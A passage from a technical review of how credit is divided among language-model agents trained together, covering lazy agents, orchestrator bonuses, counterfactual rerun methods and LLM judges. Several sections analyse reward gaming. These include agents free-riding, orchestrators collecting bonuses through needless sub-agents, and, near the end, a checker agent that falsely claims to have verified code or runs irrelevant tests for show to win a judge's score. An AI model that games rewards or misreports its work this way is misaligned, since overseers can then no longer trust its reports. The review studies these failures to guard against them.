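A team can also keep calling an agent that no longer contributes. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang who wrote the surveys) found such "lazy agents" in pairs trained with an earlier method called ReMA. In ReMA, a planning agent breaks a mathematics problem into steps and a reasoning agent carries them out, in alternating turns. Both are the same model with different prompts, and every turn receives the reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank text or repeated what the planning agent had written.

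To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything an agent wrote in one turn, then compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They defined the turn's influence as the KL divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much the probability distributions differ. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew.

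The measure detects when one agent ignores the other, but an agent's influence is not quite the same as its usefulness. Influence is large when a wrong calculation misleads the planner, and very small when the planner could have predicted a correct calculation.

Training changed the pair's accuracy only slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4% on a set of 500 problems, a difference of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's influence. More worryingly, the 7-billion-parameter ReMA pair averaged 52.0% across seven benchmarks, while a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1%. Over a longer period of training, ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps.

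Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns so that long runs don't dominate. If two correct runs have the same advantage but one has two turns and the other has six, each turn in the short run gets half of its run's weight and each turn in the long run gets a sixth. Training therefore reinforces the short run's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so this weighting favored them.

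This can only be part of the explanation. The same division gives each turn of a short failure a heavier penalty than each turn of a long one, so the formula should favour short successes and long failures, although Zhang and colleagues write that it favours short runs among failures too. The net effect on run length depends on the mix of successes and failures.

Their remedy has three parts. They stop dividing by the number of turns. They add a bonus for a step's influence, estimated by masking the step and measuring how much the probability of the step that followed changes. They then average this estimate over steps with similar meaning in other runs. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the discarded work makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

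With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter pair's average over the seven benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. With 14-billion-parameter models it rose from 57.2% to 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for a single agent. To separate the parts, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the smaller pair on four of the benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks (%) |
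|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Single agent with GRPO | 46.2 |
| Full remedy | 50.0 |
| Remedy without the influence bonus | 43.6 |
| Remedy with division by turns put back | 45.0 |
| Remedy without restarts | 47.2 |

The influence bonus matters most here, though two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. The bonus is also risky because an agent can earn it by swaying its partner in any direction. Only the shared reward for the final answer discourages the agent from swaying its partner towards a mistake.

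### How much small teams lose

Despite these failures, shared reward is a sensible default. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that it moves each agent in the right direction on average, and all the agents can learn from the same batch of runs. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies MAGRPO as the decentralized policy gradient, an established method, with a baseline taken from a group of samples. The usual alternative in multi-agent research is a central critic, an extra model that predicts the team's reward from what all the agents see and do. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes such critics as expensive and unstable for language models. A developer could instead write a separate reward for each role, but Liu and colleagues warn that these rewards take careful work to specify and can set agents against each other.

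There is decent evidence that small teams lose little by sharing a reward. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, a more precise signal did not speed up learning in teams of three. In all four of Feng and colleagues' mathematics settings, a pair trained with plain GRPO beat a single agent by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Scaling the reward separately for each agent added another 2.2 to 4.5 points, without trying to work out which agent deserved it. At least some of the trouble with shared reward therefore comes from how it is scaled.

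The lazy-agent experiments are the main evidence on the other side. Without division by turns or the influence bonus, but with restarts allowed, the pair averaged 43.6%, still below the single agent's 46.2%. Adding a separate signal for each step raised the pair's average to 50.0%. Evidently even a small team, here two agents, can lose a good deal when its agents talk for many turns and one of them can do the whole job alone.

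Liu, Hong, Feng, Zhang and their colleagues all trained teams with two or three roles. The largest systems have hundreds of agents, far more than any of these experiments, and shared reward should be much noisier at that scale.

### Paying an orchestrator to start agents

Training an orchestrator also requires judging each decision to start an agent. In the survey of orchestration, Zhang calls the effect of this decision non-identifiable, because the record of a run doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

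A made-up example shows how the record can mislead. Suppose a helper raises the success rate from 30% to 50% on hard tasks and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. Because the helper adds more on hard tasks, the orchestrator starts one on 90 of 100 hard tasks and on 10 of 100 easy ones. Runs with a helper then succeed 54.5% of the time, and runs without one succeed 84% of the time. The helper appears to do serious harm, even though it raises the success rate on both kinds of task.

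GRPO avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same task. But asking for help can still be wrongly penalized if the orchestrator does it mostly in attempts that are already going badly. If the orchestrator never starts a helper in any attempt, GRPO can't compare attempts with and without help. *E3-Orch* (2026) addresses both problems by branching a run at the orchestrator's decisions and carrying out the alternatives, but this requires extra runs.

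Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats what they return as part of the environment, like the output of a tool. Moonshot did this to avoid dividing credit between the orchestrator and its sub-agents, but it means the sub-agents never learn to work with the orchestrator. Hong and colleagues found that teaching sub-agents to do so helped, though in a much smaller system.

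The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. Moonshot added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether sub-agents would help. With this term alone, the orchestrator could earn reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The middle term, r_finish, is meant to prevent this by rewarding sub-agents' completed subtasks.

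An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out subtasks so trivial that they always finish. The danger is greatest on hard tasks. If four attempts all fail and only one of them started sub-agents, earning a bonus of 0.2, the average reward is 0.05 and that attempt gets an advantage of +0.15. Ordinary GRPO would then divide by the standard deviation, raising the advantage to +1.73, the same as for a single success in a group of four. This would happen however small the bonus was. Moonshot's version of the algorithm subtracts the average but does not divide, so the advantage stays at +0.15.

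Moonshot also reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. In its launch post on the Kimi website, it describes this as encouraging parallel work early, then shifting the focus to success at the task. By the end, the orchestrator earns no reward for using sub-agents that do not improve the result. But r_perf alone does not penalize it for using them either, so an orchestrator that learned to create them early in training could keep doing so.

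Pressure to divide the work well comes from the way Moonshot counts steps. It limits runs by their critical steps, which are the steps that someone waiting for the answer would have to sit through:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three parallel sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps: one for the orchestrator and 30 for the slowest sub-agent. Splitting the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps lowers the count to 19. A fourth sub-agent that wastes 30 steps alongside the original three leaves the count at 31, so the count discourages slow work but not wasted tokens.

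On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, the trained swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent that clears out its old context scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage on that test may come from having more context space. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached the same levels of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show what any one term of the reward contributed.

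*SwarmBench* (2026) measures how many sub-agents run at once separately from how much time they save. Of the models tested, Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This shows why a count of active agents makes a poor reward, though it doesn't prove that K2.5 learned to start agents needlessly. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes another reward that uses such a count. The reward has four terms, and half of one depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. Redundant calls could meet that threshold as well as useful ones, though a separate efficiency term creates an opposing incentive.

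The decision to stop gets even less attention than the decision to start. In work up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains it. Shared reward trains it indirectly. In the mathematics team that Feng and colleagues used, the verifier ends a run by accepting the solution, and that choice gets the run's advantage, as every other choice in the run does. ReMA's division by turns unintentionally rewarded early stopping. But a run that has stopped contains no evidence about what another round would have achieved, and the only direct way to find out is to return to the stopping point and let the team continue.

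## Measuring a contribution by removing or replacing it

Counterfactual credit compares a team's actual result with the result it would have had if one contribution had been absent or different. Several training methods measure it by rerunning all or part of the team with that one change. Some remove a whole agent, and others replace a single message.

### Difference rewards and COMA

The idea is older than language-model agents. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have earned if one agent had taken a fixed default action:

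difference reward for agent i = R(all actions) − R(same actions, but i takes the default)

Suppose a team of robots earns one point for each different rock it photographs, and the default is to take no photograph. If two robots photograph the same rock, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the other robot's photograph would still earn the team the point.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA in 2018. It uses a critic to estimate the value of each action an agent could take, then replaces the fixed default with an average over those actions. This averaging is impractical for text.

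These methods were designed for settings where going back to try another action is impractical or impossible. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that language-model teams often don't have this limitation. If a log contains everything the agents read, a developer can restore the team to an earlier point, change something and see what happens.

### Running the team without one agent

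Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply removal to a pair of agents. In their method, CCPO, a Thinker writes out reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the problem without the Thinker's text, which gives

Thinker's credit = team's reward − reward of the Solver alone

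If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when only the team is right, −1 when only the lone Solver is right, and 0 otherwise. The Solver can't be tested by removal because the team can't answer without it. Its reward combines the team's result with its own solo result.

Li and colleagues argue that this discourages free-riding, since a Thinker that makes no difference gets no credit. But GRPO also subtracts the average credit across attempts, which cancels much of the effect. Suppose the Solver alone always gets a problem right, while the pair gets it right in three of four attempts. The Thinker's credits are 0, 0, 0 and −1, which average −0.25. Subtracting that average leaves +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure, the same values that shared rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would give.

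If the lone Solver succeeds only sometimes, its results change the Thinker's credits at random, because the Solver produced them without seeing the Thinker's text. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these random changes add noise but leave the average direction of training unchanged. Li and colleagues also reshape the credits before normalizing them. Any real advantage over shared reward must therefore come from that reshaping, the division, or the Solver's different reward.

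CCPO's results against shared reward are mixed. With GRPO, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on a set of 500 problems for all four models tested. Across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, it scored higher in 13 and lower in 5. With another optimizer, GSPO, it scored higher in 7 of 15 comparisons, lower in 5 and the same in 3. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than shared reward.

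SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), assigns credit in a team with a planner and several workers. It masks one worker at a time in a finished run, keeps the other agents' interactions, and measures the change in the final reward. This is leave-one-out credit, and it needs one masked run per worker. Although SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, the method does not average over the orders in which the team could assemble. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Every agent also receives the shared reward and a score for valid tool calls.

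Suppose a run with three workers succeeds, and it would fail if the first worker were masked but not if either of the others were. The workers get credits of 1, 0 and 0, and the planner gets their average, 0.33, before weighting. A fourth worker that changed nothing would lower the planner's credit to 0.25, which discourages the planner from starting needless workers.

Across four benchmarks of search and question answering, SHARP averaged 32.6% accuracy. The best comparison team, which used only a shared reward for the answer, averaged 30.8%, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9%. SHARP beat the comparison team by 3.8 points on MuSiQue but by only 0.2 on FRAMES. On MuSiQue, adding credit for the planner alone raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, for the workers alone to 48.0%, and for both to 50.8%.

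### Replacing one message

C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation, measures the value of a single message. It restores the run to just before the message, so that the agent has exactly the same context, and samples several alternatives from that agent. The rest of the team then finishes the task from each one, and C3 computes

credit of a message = average reward after it − average reward after the alternatives

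Suppose the shop's planner writes two briefs about the missing orders, and the solver attempts four repairs from each. To keep the example short, there is no checker.

| Brief | Repairs that pass | Credit for the brief | Credit for each passing repair | Credit for each failing repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the refund warning | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Without the warning | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

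The one solver attempt that succeeds despite the bad brief gets +1.00, while the brief gets −0.50. Under shared reward with the group average subtracted, both would get +0.50 for that attempt. C3 also compares each solver attempt only with others made from the same brief.

Reusing the two briefs across eight repairs takes 10 messages in total, whereas eight separate attempts by two agents would take 16. Chen and colleagues used this arrangement to train a pair of agents on mathematics and compared it with MAGRPO and a method with a central critic, giving each method eight final answers per problem. Over five training runs, C3 averaged 82.8% on the 500-problem set, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for the critic method. On the two easier benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO were within 0.2 points of each other.

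Those tests limited each output to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 and one training run per method, C3 gained 2.3 points over the untrained model on a different set of benchmarks, and the critic method gained 1.2. C3's large advantage on the 500 problems may therefore depend partly on the short limit.

Chen and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the credits by estimating each message's value from 16 fresh continuations and comparing the resulting ranking with C3's, which used four. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best possible score on this test. A critic trained on the same runs scored 0.29, and giving it two or four times as much data did not raise it to C3's level.

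This accuracy depends on restoring everything that affects the rest of the run to its earlier state, including the text, the shop's code and any memory the agents keep outside their messages. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when something relevant stays hidden. In their experiments, the agents' input was all recorded text.

### Branching every agent's output

*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains three agents to answer questions about long conversations. A builder extracts facts from the conversation, a summarizer condenses them, and a responder answers using the facts and the summary. In TreeMem, the paper's method, the builder writes G sets of facts, the summarizer writes J summaries of each set, and the responder writes K answers from each summary and its facts, which gives a tree with G × J × K answers. Each set of facts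 gets the average reward of the J × K answers that depend on it, each summary gets the average of its K answers, and each answer gets its own reward.

TreeMem then picks one path at random below each set of facts and uses GRPO to compare the G chosen paths. This loses some of the benefit of branching. The summaries it compares come from different sets of facts, so a summarizer that happens to get good facts still tends to score above average. Branching therefore averages out only the luck in what later agents do. The responder gets the same reward for its answer as it would under shared reward.

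On PersonaMem, which tests memory of long conversations, TreeMem's reported accuracy with Qwen models averaged 71.7% over three conversation lengths, compared with 61.3% for shared reward. With Llama models, the figures were 70.0% and 64.3%. Removing branching credit from either the builder or the summarizer lowered the Qwen average to 63.3%.

Some of the gain may come from sampling more answers, which would also reduce the noise in shared reward. Mao and colleagues report that branching added little time per training step and reduced the number of steps needed. Performance rose as J and K increased from one towards four, with diminishing gains.

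### Separate signals for success and failure

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (November 2025), Yang, Mallick and colleagues proposed treating successful and failed runs differently. After a success, a developer would calculate each agent's Shapley value by rerunning the team with different groups of agents replaced by a simple stand-in. A judge, possibly another language model, would then divide each agent's credit among its messages. The judge would label a message +1 if it furthered the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it worked against that contribution and 0 if it did neither.

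After a failure, the judge would look for the first harmful message. Training would then teach the agent to prefer a better message in the same context. Messages that tried to repair the damage could still earn credit. Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value offers little guidance after a failure because the credits must add up to the reward, which is zero.

The proposal has no experiments, and two of its steps do not work as described. An agent's message credits do not always add up to the agent's own credit, although the proposal states that they do. For example, if an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, +1 and −1, the formula gives the messages credits of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which total only 0.2.

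The search for the first error can also miss an error that a later message repairs, because it checks the middle of the run and moves to the later half if the judge finds nothing wrong so far. Suppose message 2 in a run of eight introduces an error, message 4 repairs it, and message 7 introduces another. The judge checks the run up to message 4 and finds the work on track, so the search moves on and wrongly identifies message 7 as the first error. To catch repaired errors, the search may have to check every message in turn.

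The table gives the number of runs that each method needs.

| Method | Change | Runs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | Remove the Thinker | About one Solver-only answer per team attempt | 8 extra answers for 8 attempts |
| SHARP | Mask one worker | One masked run per worker per attempt | 24 extra runs for 8 attempts with 3 workers |
| C3 | Replace one message | n alternatives × c continuations at each message, counting only the part after it | 160 partial runs for a chain of 10 messages with n = c = 4 |
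| TreeMem | Branch every agent's output | G × J × K answers instead of G | 32 answers instead of 8 with J = K = 2 |
| Yang and colleagues, exact | Replace every possible group of agents | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n agents | 1,024 runs for 10 agents |
| Yang and colleagues, sampled | Add agents in M random orders | About M × n runs | 200 runs for 10 agents and 20 orders |
| Ben-Gal and Tong | Remove one answer from a router's choices | None | 0 extra runs |

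### Estimating removal without extra runs

A router makes removal cheap because every agent has already written an answer. The obstacle is that only the selected answer gets a reward, so a developer has to estimate how the others would have scored. Ben-Gal and Tong start with a prediction for each answer. When the router selects an answer, they correct its prediction:

estimated reward = prediction + (actual reward − prediction) / probability of selection

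Dividing the prediction error by the probability that the router selects an answer makes the estimate match the true reward on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose a correct answer has a true reward of 1 and a predicted reward of 0.5, and the router selects it 2% of the time. The estimate stays at 0.5 in 98% of runs and is 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.02 = 25.5 in the other 2%, which averages to 1.

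Ben-Gal and Tong measured the effect on three small Llama agents answering grade-school math problems. They divided the average squared size of each signal's updates by that of shared reward on the same runs, so a value below 1 means less noise than shared reward.

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |
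| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Exact removal, with every answer graded | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The corrected estimate became noisier during training because the router grew more confident and selected some agents very rarely. Exact removal was much less noisy than shared reward throughout, so the problem was the estimation. The hybrid signal leaves out the division when it estimates what the team would have earned without the agent. As a result, it no longer measures the agent's contribution correctly, but it still trains the agent in the right direction on average. The hybrid signal's prediction for an answer is the share of other answers to the problem that reach the same final number.

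For the agent that the router selected most often, the hybrid signal was only slightly less noisy than shared reward after training, with 0.93 times the noise. The overall ratio rose to 1.10 when a learned prediction replaced agreement between answers, and to 1.92 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so in both cases the hybrid signal was noisier than shared reward.

Lower noise did not help the three-agent team learn. Over seven training runs per signal, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with shared reward, 3.4 with the corrected removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences are too small to show that one signal worked better than another. One agent also collapsed in a run with the hybrid signal. Ben-Gal and Tong had registered four predictions about this training in advance, and all four failed.

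Removal was expected to matter more in larger teams, where shared reward is noisier. Measurements before training supported this. For one role, a removal estimate based on agreement had 41% of the noise of shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine.

The nine-agent experiment had three untrained agents and two trained roles with three copies each. In each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The copies started identical and saw the same selected answers and rewards. The router chose uniformly at random, so the removal estimate never divided by a probability below one ninth, and winner-take-all was unbiased.

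| Learning rate | Gain with shared reward | Gain with winner-take-all | Gain with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The gains are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points. At the three lowest rates, which Ben-Gal and Tong chose in advance for the main test, the copy trained on removal beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was 0.000075. Removal worked best at a rate of 0.00002, twice the best rate for shared reward. At that rate, 4 of 10 copies trained on shared reward and none trained on removal collapsed, meaning they ended more than five points below the untrained agent.

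This is good evidence that removal can speed up learning when shared reward is very noisy. But removal beat winner-take-all in only 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance, and both methods benefited from the random router. A useful router favors better answers, which can bring back the small selection probabilities that made the corrected estimate noisy. The nine agents never read each other's work, so the result may not carry over to a chain such as the shop's.

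In a smaller check, Ben-Gal and Tong used eight simplified systems where they could calculate gradients exactly. Winner-take-all always ended below shared reward, and the less noisy of two unbiased signals led to faster learning in 36 of 40 pairs. In another small check, they tested a rule for choosing which extra answers to grade on a budget of 25%. The removal estimates had 24% of the error they had when grading was spread evenly.

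### Where removal misleads

Deleting an agent can stop a chain, so developers often replace the agent with an empty message. The next agent may then receive an input it never gets in normal use. If the shop's solver gets no brief, it might search the code itself and find the refund problem, which would make the planner look harmful. Or it might struggle because it has always had a brief, which would make even a bad brief look valuable. Neither result shows whether the planner should have written a different brief.

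Chen and colleagues prove that more runs cannot fix this mismatch. When the next agent reads the message word for word, its inputs with and without the sender differ by at least the probability that the sender writes a non-empty message, which is close to 1 for most agents. The resulting error shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so it does not change which one ranks highest, but it matters when a developer compares credit between agents.

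As in Shapley's glove example, removal also undervalues agents that can do each other's job. Suppose each of two workers has an independent 80% chance of finding a fact, and the team needs only one of them to succeed. Together they succeed 96% of the time. In the 64% of runs where both find the fact, masking either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Each gets credit only in the 16% of runs where it alone finds the fact.

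In SHARP, this can teach the planner to give up a useful backup worker. Adding a second worker makes the team succeed more often, which raises the shared part of the reward from 0.80 to 0.96, but it lowers the planner's average credit from 0.80 to 0.16. The credit falls four times as much as the shared reward rises, so the planner gets a higher total reward by starting one worker if the credit has more than a quarter of the shared reward's weight.

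After training with SHARP, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, leaving about 83% with none. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these calls were redundant or neutral, but some may have been backups, or sound work in runs that failed for another reason. Masking can also miss a contribution if another agent has copied the worker's finding into its own message, because that copy stays in the run.

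Replacing a message instead of removing an agent avoids the empty brief, but it can compare only messages the agent might write. If the shop's planner never mentions refunds, every brief C3 samples will lack the warning, so the briefs will get similar credit and training will have no good example to reinforce.

### Why credit for single messages remains rare

In a survey of work up to May 2026, Zhang found only one method, C3, that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages in a team. Chen and colleagues cite another, which reruns the team with one message removed. Only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which covers work up to the end of July, are designed for multiple agents.

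One reason is the amount of computation required. Doubling the length of a run doubles the number of messages to test and roughly doubles how much must be rerun after each one, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the length. For a run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, like the software repairs described earlier, testing two alternatives at every turn, with four continuations of each, would take about as much computation as 250 full runs. If all turns were equally long, that would be about 33 million tokens for one software fault.

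Single messages also tend to matter less in longer chains. Chen and colleagues sampled four versions of a team's opening message, continued each four times, and checked whether two halves of those runs ranked the versions in the same order. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a two-agent chain, 0.16 for three agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Adding agents did not in itself make the credits noisier. For n alternatives that share B runs, the noise follows

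variance of a credit = σ² · n² / (B · (n − 1))

where σ² is how much the reward varies after a given message. This formula has no term for the number of agents, and the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times what it predicts. The main change was in the true differences between the opening messages, whose variance fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain. From these figures, matching the two-agent chain's agreement would take about 110 continuations of each message in each half, instead of two.

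Estimating credit from existing logs would avoid the reruns, but Zhang proves that text alone may not be enough to tell even whether a message helped or hurt. Suppose the planner includes a refund warning in half its briefs, depending on something the log does not record, and every run succeeds. Two different situations could produce this same log. In the first, the runs with a warning would have failed without it, and the other runs would still have succeeded with one. Always warning would then succeed 50 percentage points more often than never warning. In the second, the runs without a warning would have failed with one, and the other runs would have succeeded either way. Always warning would then succeed 50 points less often.

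## Letting a language model divide the credit

A developer can have a language model read the record of a run and decide how much credit each agent deserves. This takes far fewer tokens than rerunning the team. Testing alternatives at every turn of a 131,000-token software repair would take about 33 million tokens by the earlier estimate, whereas reading the whole record once for each of three agents takes about 400,000. A model can also use information that rewards don't contain. If the shop's planner records the refund problem in its notes but leaves it out of the brief, a model that reads both can spot the omission from a single run.

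However, the model may be wrong about what the omission changed. Zhang treats such scores as proxies for credit unless someone has calibrated them against interventions, such as replacing a message and letting the run continue. The papers usually call the scoring model a critic, but calling it a judge avoids confusion with critics that learn to predict a team's reward.

### Judges in small simulated worlds

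In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to train teams of small neural networks in grid worlds. In one world, two satellite robots carry mirror segments to a telescope, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of zero. Their method, LLM-MCA, uses Gemma-7B, a small open model, as a judge. The judge's prompt contains the rules, the goal and a warning that too few or too many agents may join a subtask. The judge receives batches of runs, including every agent's observations and actions and the team's reward. It gives each agent a number for each time step, with an explanation. The networks train on these numbers instead of the team's reward.

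LLM-MCA did better on average than three established methods that do not use a language model. Across seven versions of a foraging game, in which agents must often work together to collect food, it averaged 0.93 out of 1, and the best of the three averaged 0.85. In a simulated warehouse, it averaged 13.3, and the best of the three averaged 1.8.

These gains may come from the judge's information about the task rather than from dividing the credit. The judge's prompt included the rules of each game, and the judge rewarded agents for intermediate goals, so the networks got useful feedback much earlier. A fairer comparison would give every agent the judge's total score, undivided. In an extension called LLM-TACA, the judge also assigned goals to the agents during training, which raised the averages to 0.98 and 24.1. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the judge's information about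 the task.

The judge in another method never reads a run at all. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a description of a game and its state, and had it write a short program that computes credit. Each agent's network estimates Qᵢ, the future reward it expects from an action, and the program combines the estimates:

Q_total = Σ wᵢ(state) · Qᵢ + b(state)

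Training adjusts the networks until Q_total matches the reward the team receives plus the estimated reward still to come. It corrects each agent's estimate in proportion to that agent's weight wᵢ, so the weights act as credit. The established method QMIX trains an extra network to produce the weights, whereas QLLM uses a program that stays fixed throughout training. The language model writes several candidate programs, and ordinary software runs each one to catch errors. A language model acting as evaluator then chooses among them by reading the code, without data on how well the programs train a team.

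A person can read the program too, and the one for a football exercise shows how crude such a rule can be. On a pitch two units long, when the ball is 0.3 units from the goal, the player with the ball gets about 99.5% of the weight. A teammate 0.5 units from the goal gets about 0.2%, even if their run has just drawn a defender away.

QLLM still outperformed its rivals, including QMIX and COMA, in foraging, football and two difficult StarCraft battles. But a person might have written an equally good rule. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same possibility about its own results. Its three foraging agents succeeded in 0.1% of episodes without extra rewards, and in over 94% with extra rewards weighted by a language model. Weights set by hand would plausibly have worked as well, but the study did not test them.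 Letting the model keep revising the weights worked in foraging but was catastrophic in another task, where the changing rewards disrupted learning.

### Judges in teams of language models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Multi-Agent Learning*, trained four language-model agents to operate phone apps. In their system, CollabUIAgents, the agents exchange messages for three rounds before each step. Each agent proposes an action in every round, and the team takes the action chosen by a majority vote over the 12 proposals. GPT-4o acts as the judge and marks each proposal 1 or 0. It receives a description of the screen, the history, the task and all 12 proposals, but no information about whether the run succeeded.

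For every approved proposal, another model writes a deliberately poor alternative, and training teaches the agent to prefer the approved one. He and colleagues chose this design because the judge makes mistakes, and even a mediocre approved proposal should be better than the poor alternative. The scheme can also use sensible steps from failed runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AndroidWorld, where the agents trained, and on MobileMiniWoB++, where they did not.

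| Training | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before team training | 21.4 | 53.2 |
| Imitating the approved actions | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Preferences between whole runs, without the judge | 25.0 | 56.4 |
| Preferring approved actions to poor ones | 29.3 | 61.2 |

The judge's marks helped only a little when the agents just imitated the approved actions. Most of the gain appeared when training paired those actions with poor ones. The full method beat training without the judge by 4.3 points on AndroidWorld, or five of its 116 tasks. None of these versions gave all the agents the same mark at each step, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of dividing credit between them. GPT-4o was also far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter agents, which may have learned from its marks how to use a phone as well as which of them had contributed.

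A judge that does not need the outcome is useful where there is no automatic check for success. He et al. continued the training on websites without human-labelled data. On a separate web benchmark, the share of correct steps rose from 17.7% to 34.7%.

The judge can also give credit in words. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises the agents' instructions and leaves their parameters unchanged. The judge reads a complete run and writes how each agent's actions helped or hurt the outcome. A second model call turns each agent's feedback into a proposed change to its instructions. Further calls merge the proposals from several runs, drop suggestions that seem to apply only to one run, and rewrite the instructions. In the shop, the planner's new instructions might include "List every other program that uses the code you want changed."

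LangMARL scored higher than seven other ways of prompting agents or revising their prompts. With GPT-3.5-turbo agents, its lead over the best alternative was 1.1 points on questions that require several facts, 2.2 on mathematics and 3.1 on programming. The leads were often larger in simulated games played by GPT-4o-mini agents. In one where 20 pistons must work together to move a ball, LangMARL scored 22.9 and the best alternative scored 14.3.

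When Yao and colleagues replaced individual credit with a shared reward, the agents learned more slowly and less steadily and finished with lower scores. This is more direct evidence for dividing credit than the comparisons in the other papers. But if the shared-reward version also left out the judge's written analysis, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing credit. Yao and colleagues consider long tasks such as software development a major weakness of the method, because errors can spread over hundreds of steps before the result is known.

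### How agents can game a judge

A judge's errors do more harm when agents train on its scores. Random errors tend to cancel over many runs, but agents learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as one toward confident prose or visible effort.

Suppose the shop's checker reviews the same repair four times and does equally good work each time. In one review it adds, "I confirmed that no other program uses this function," although it never looked. If the judge gives that review 0.8 and the others 0.7, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if only that review had led to a successful repair, so training makes the false claim more common. The score fails Ben-Gal and Tong's test for a safe training signal because the gap between the score and the team's reward depends on what the agent wrote.

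Giving the judge the harness's record of tool calls would expose this claim, because the record would contain no search for other uses of the function. The record would help less against effort made for show. If a checker ran 20 irrelevant tests, the record would show 20 real tool calls, and the judge would have to understand the software well enough to see that they proved nothing.

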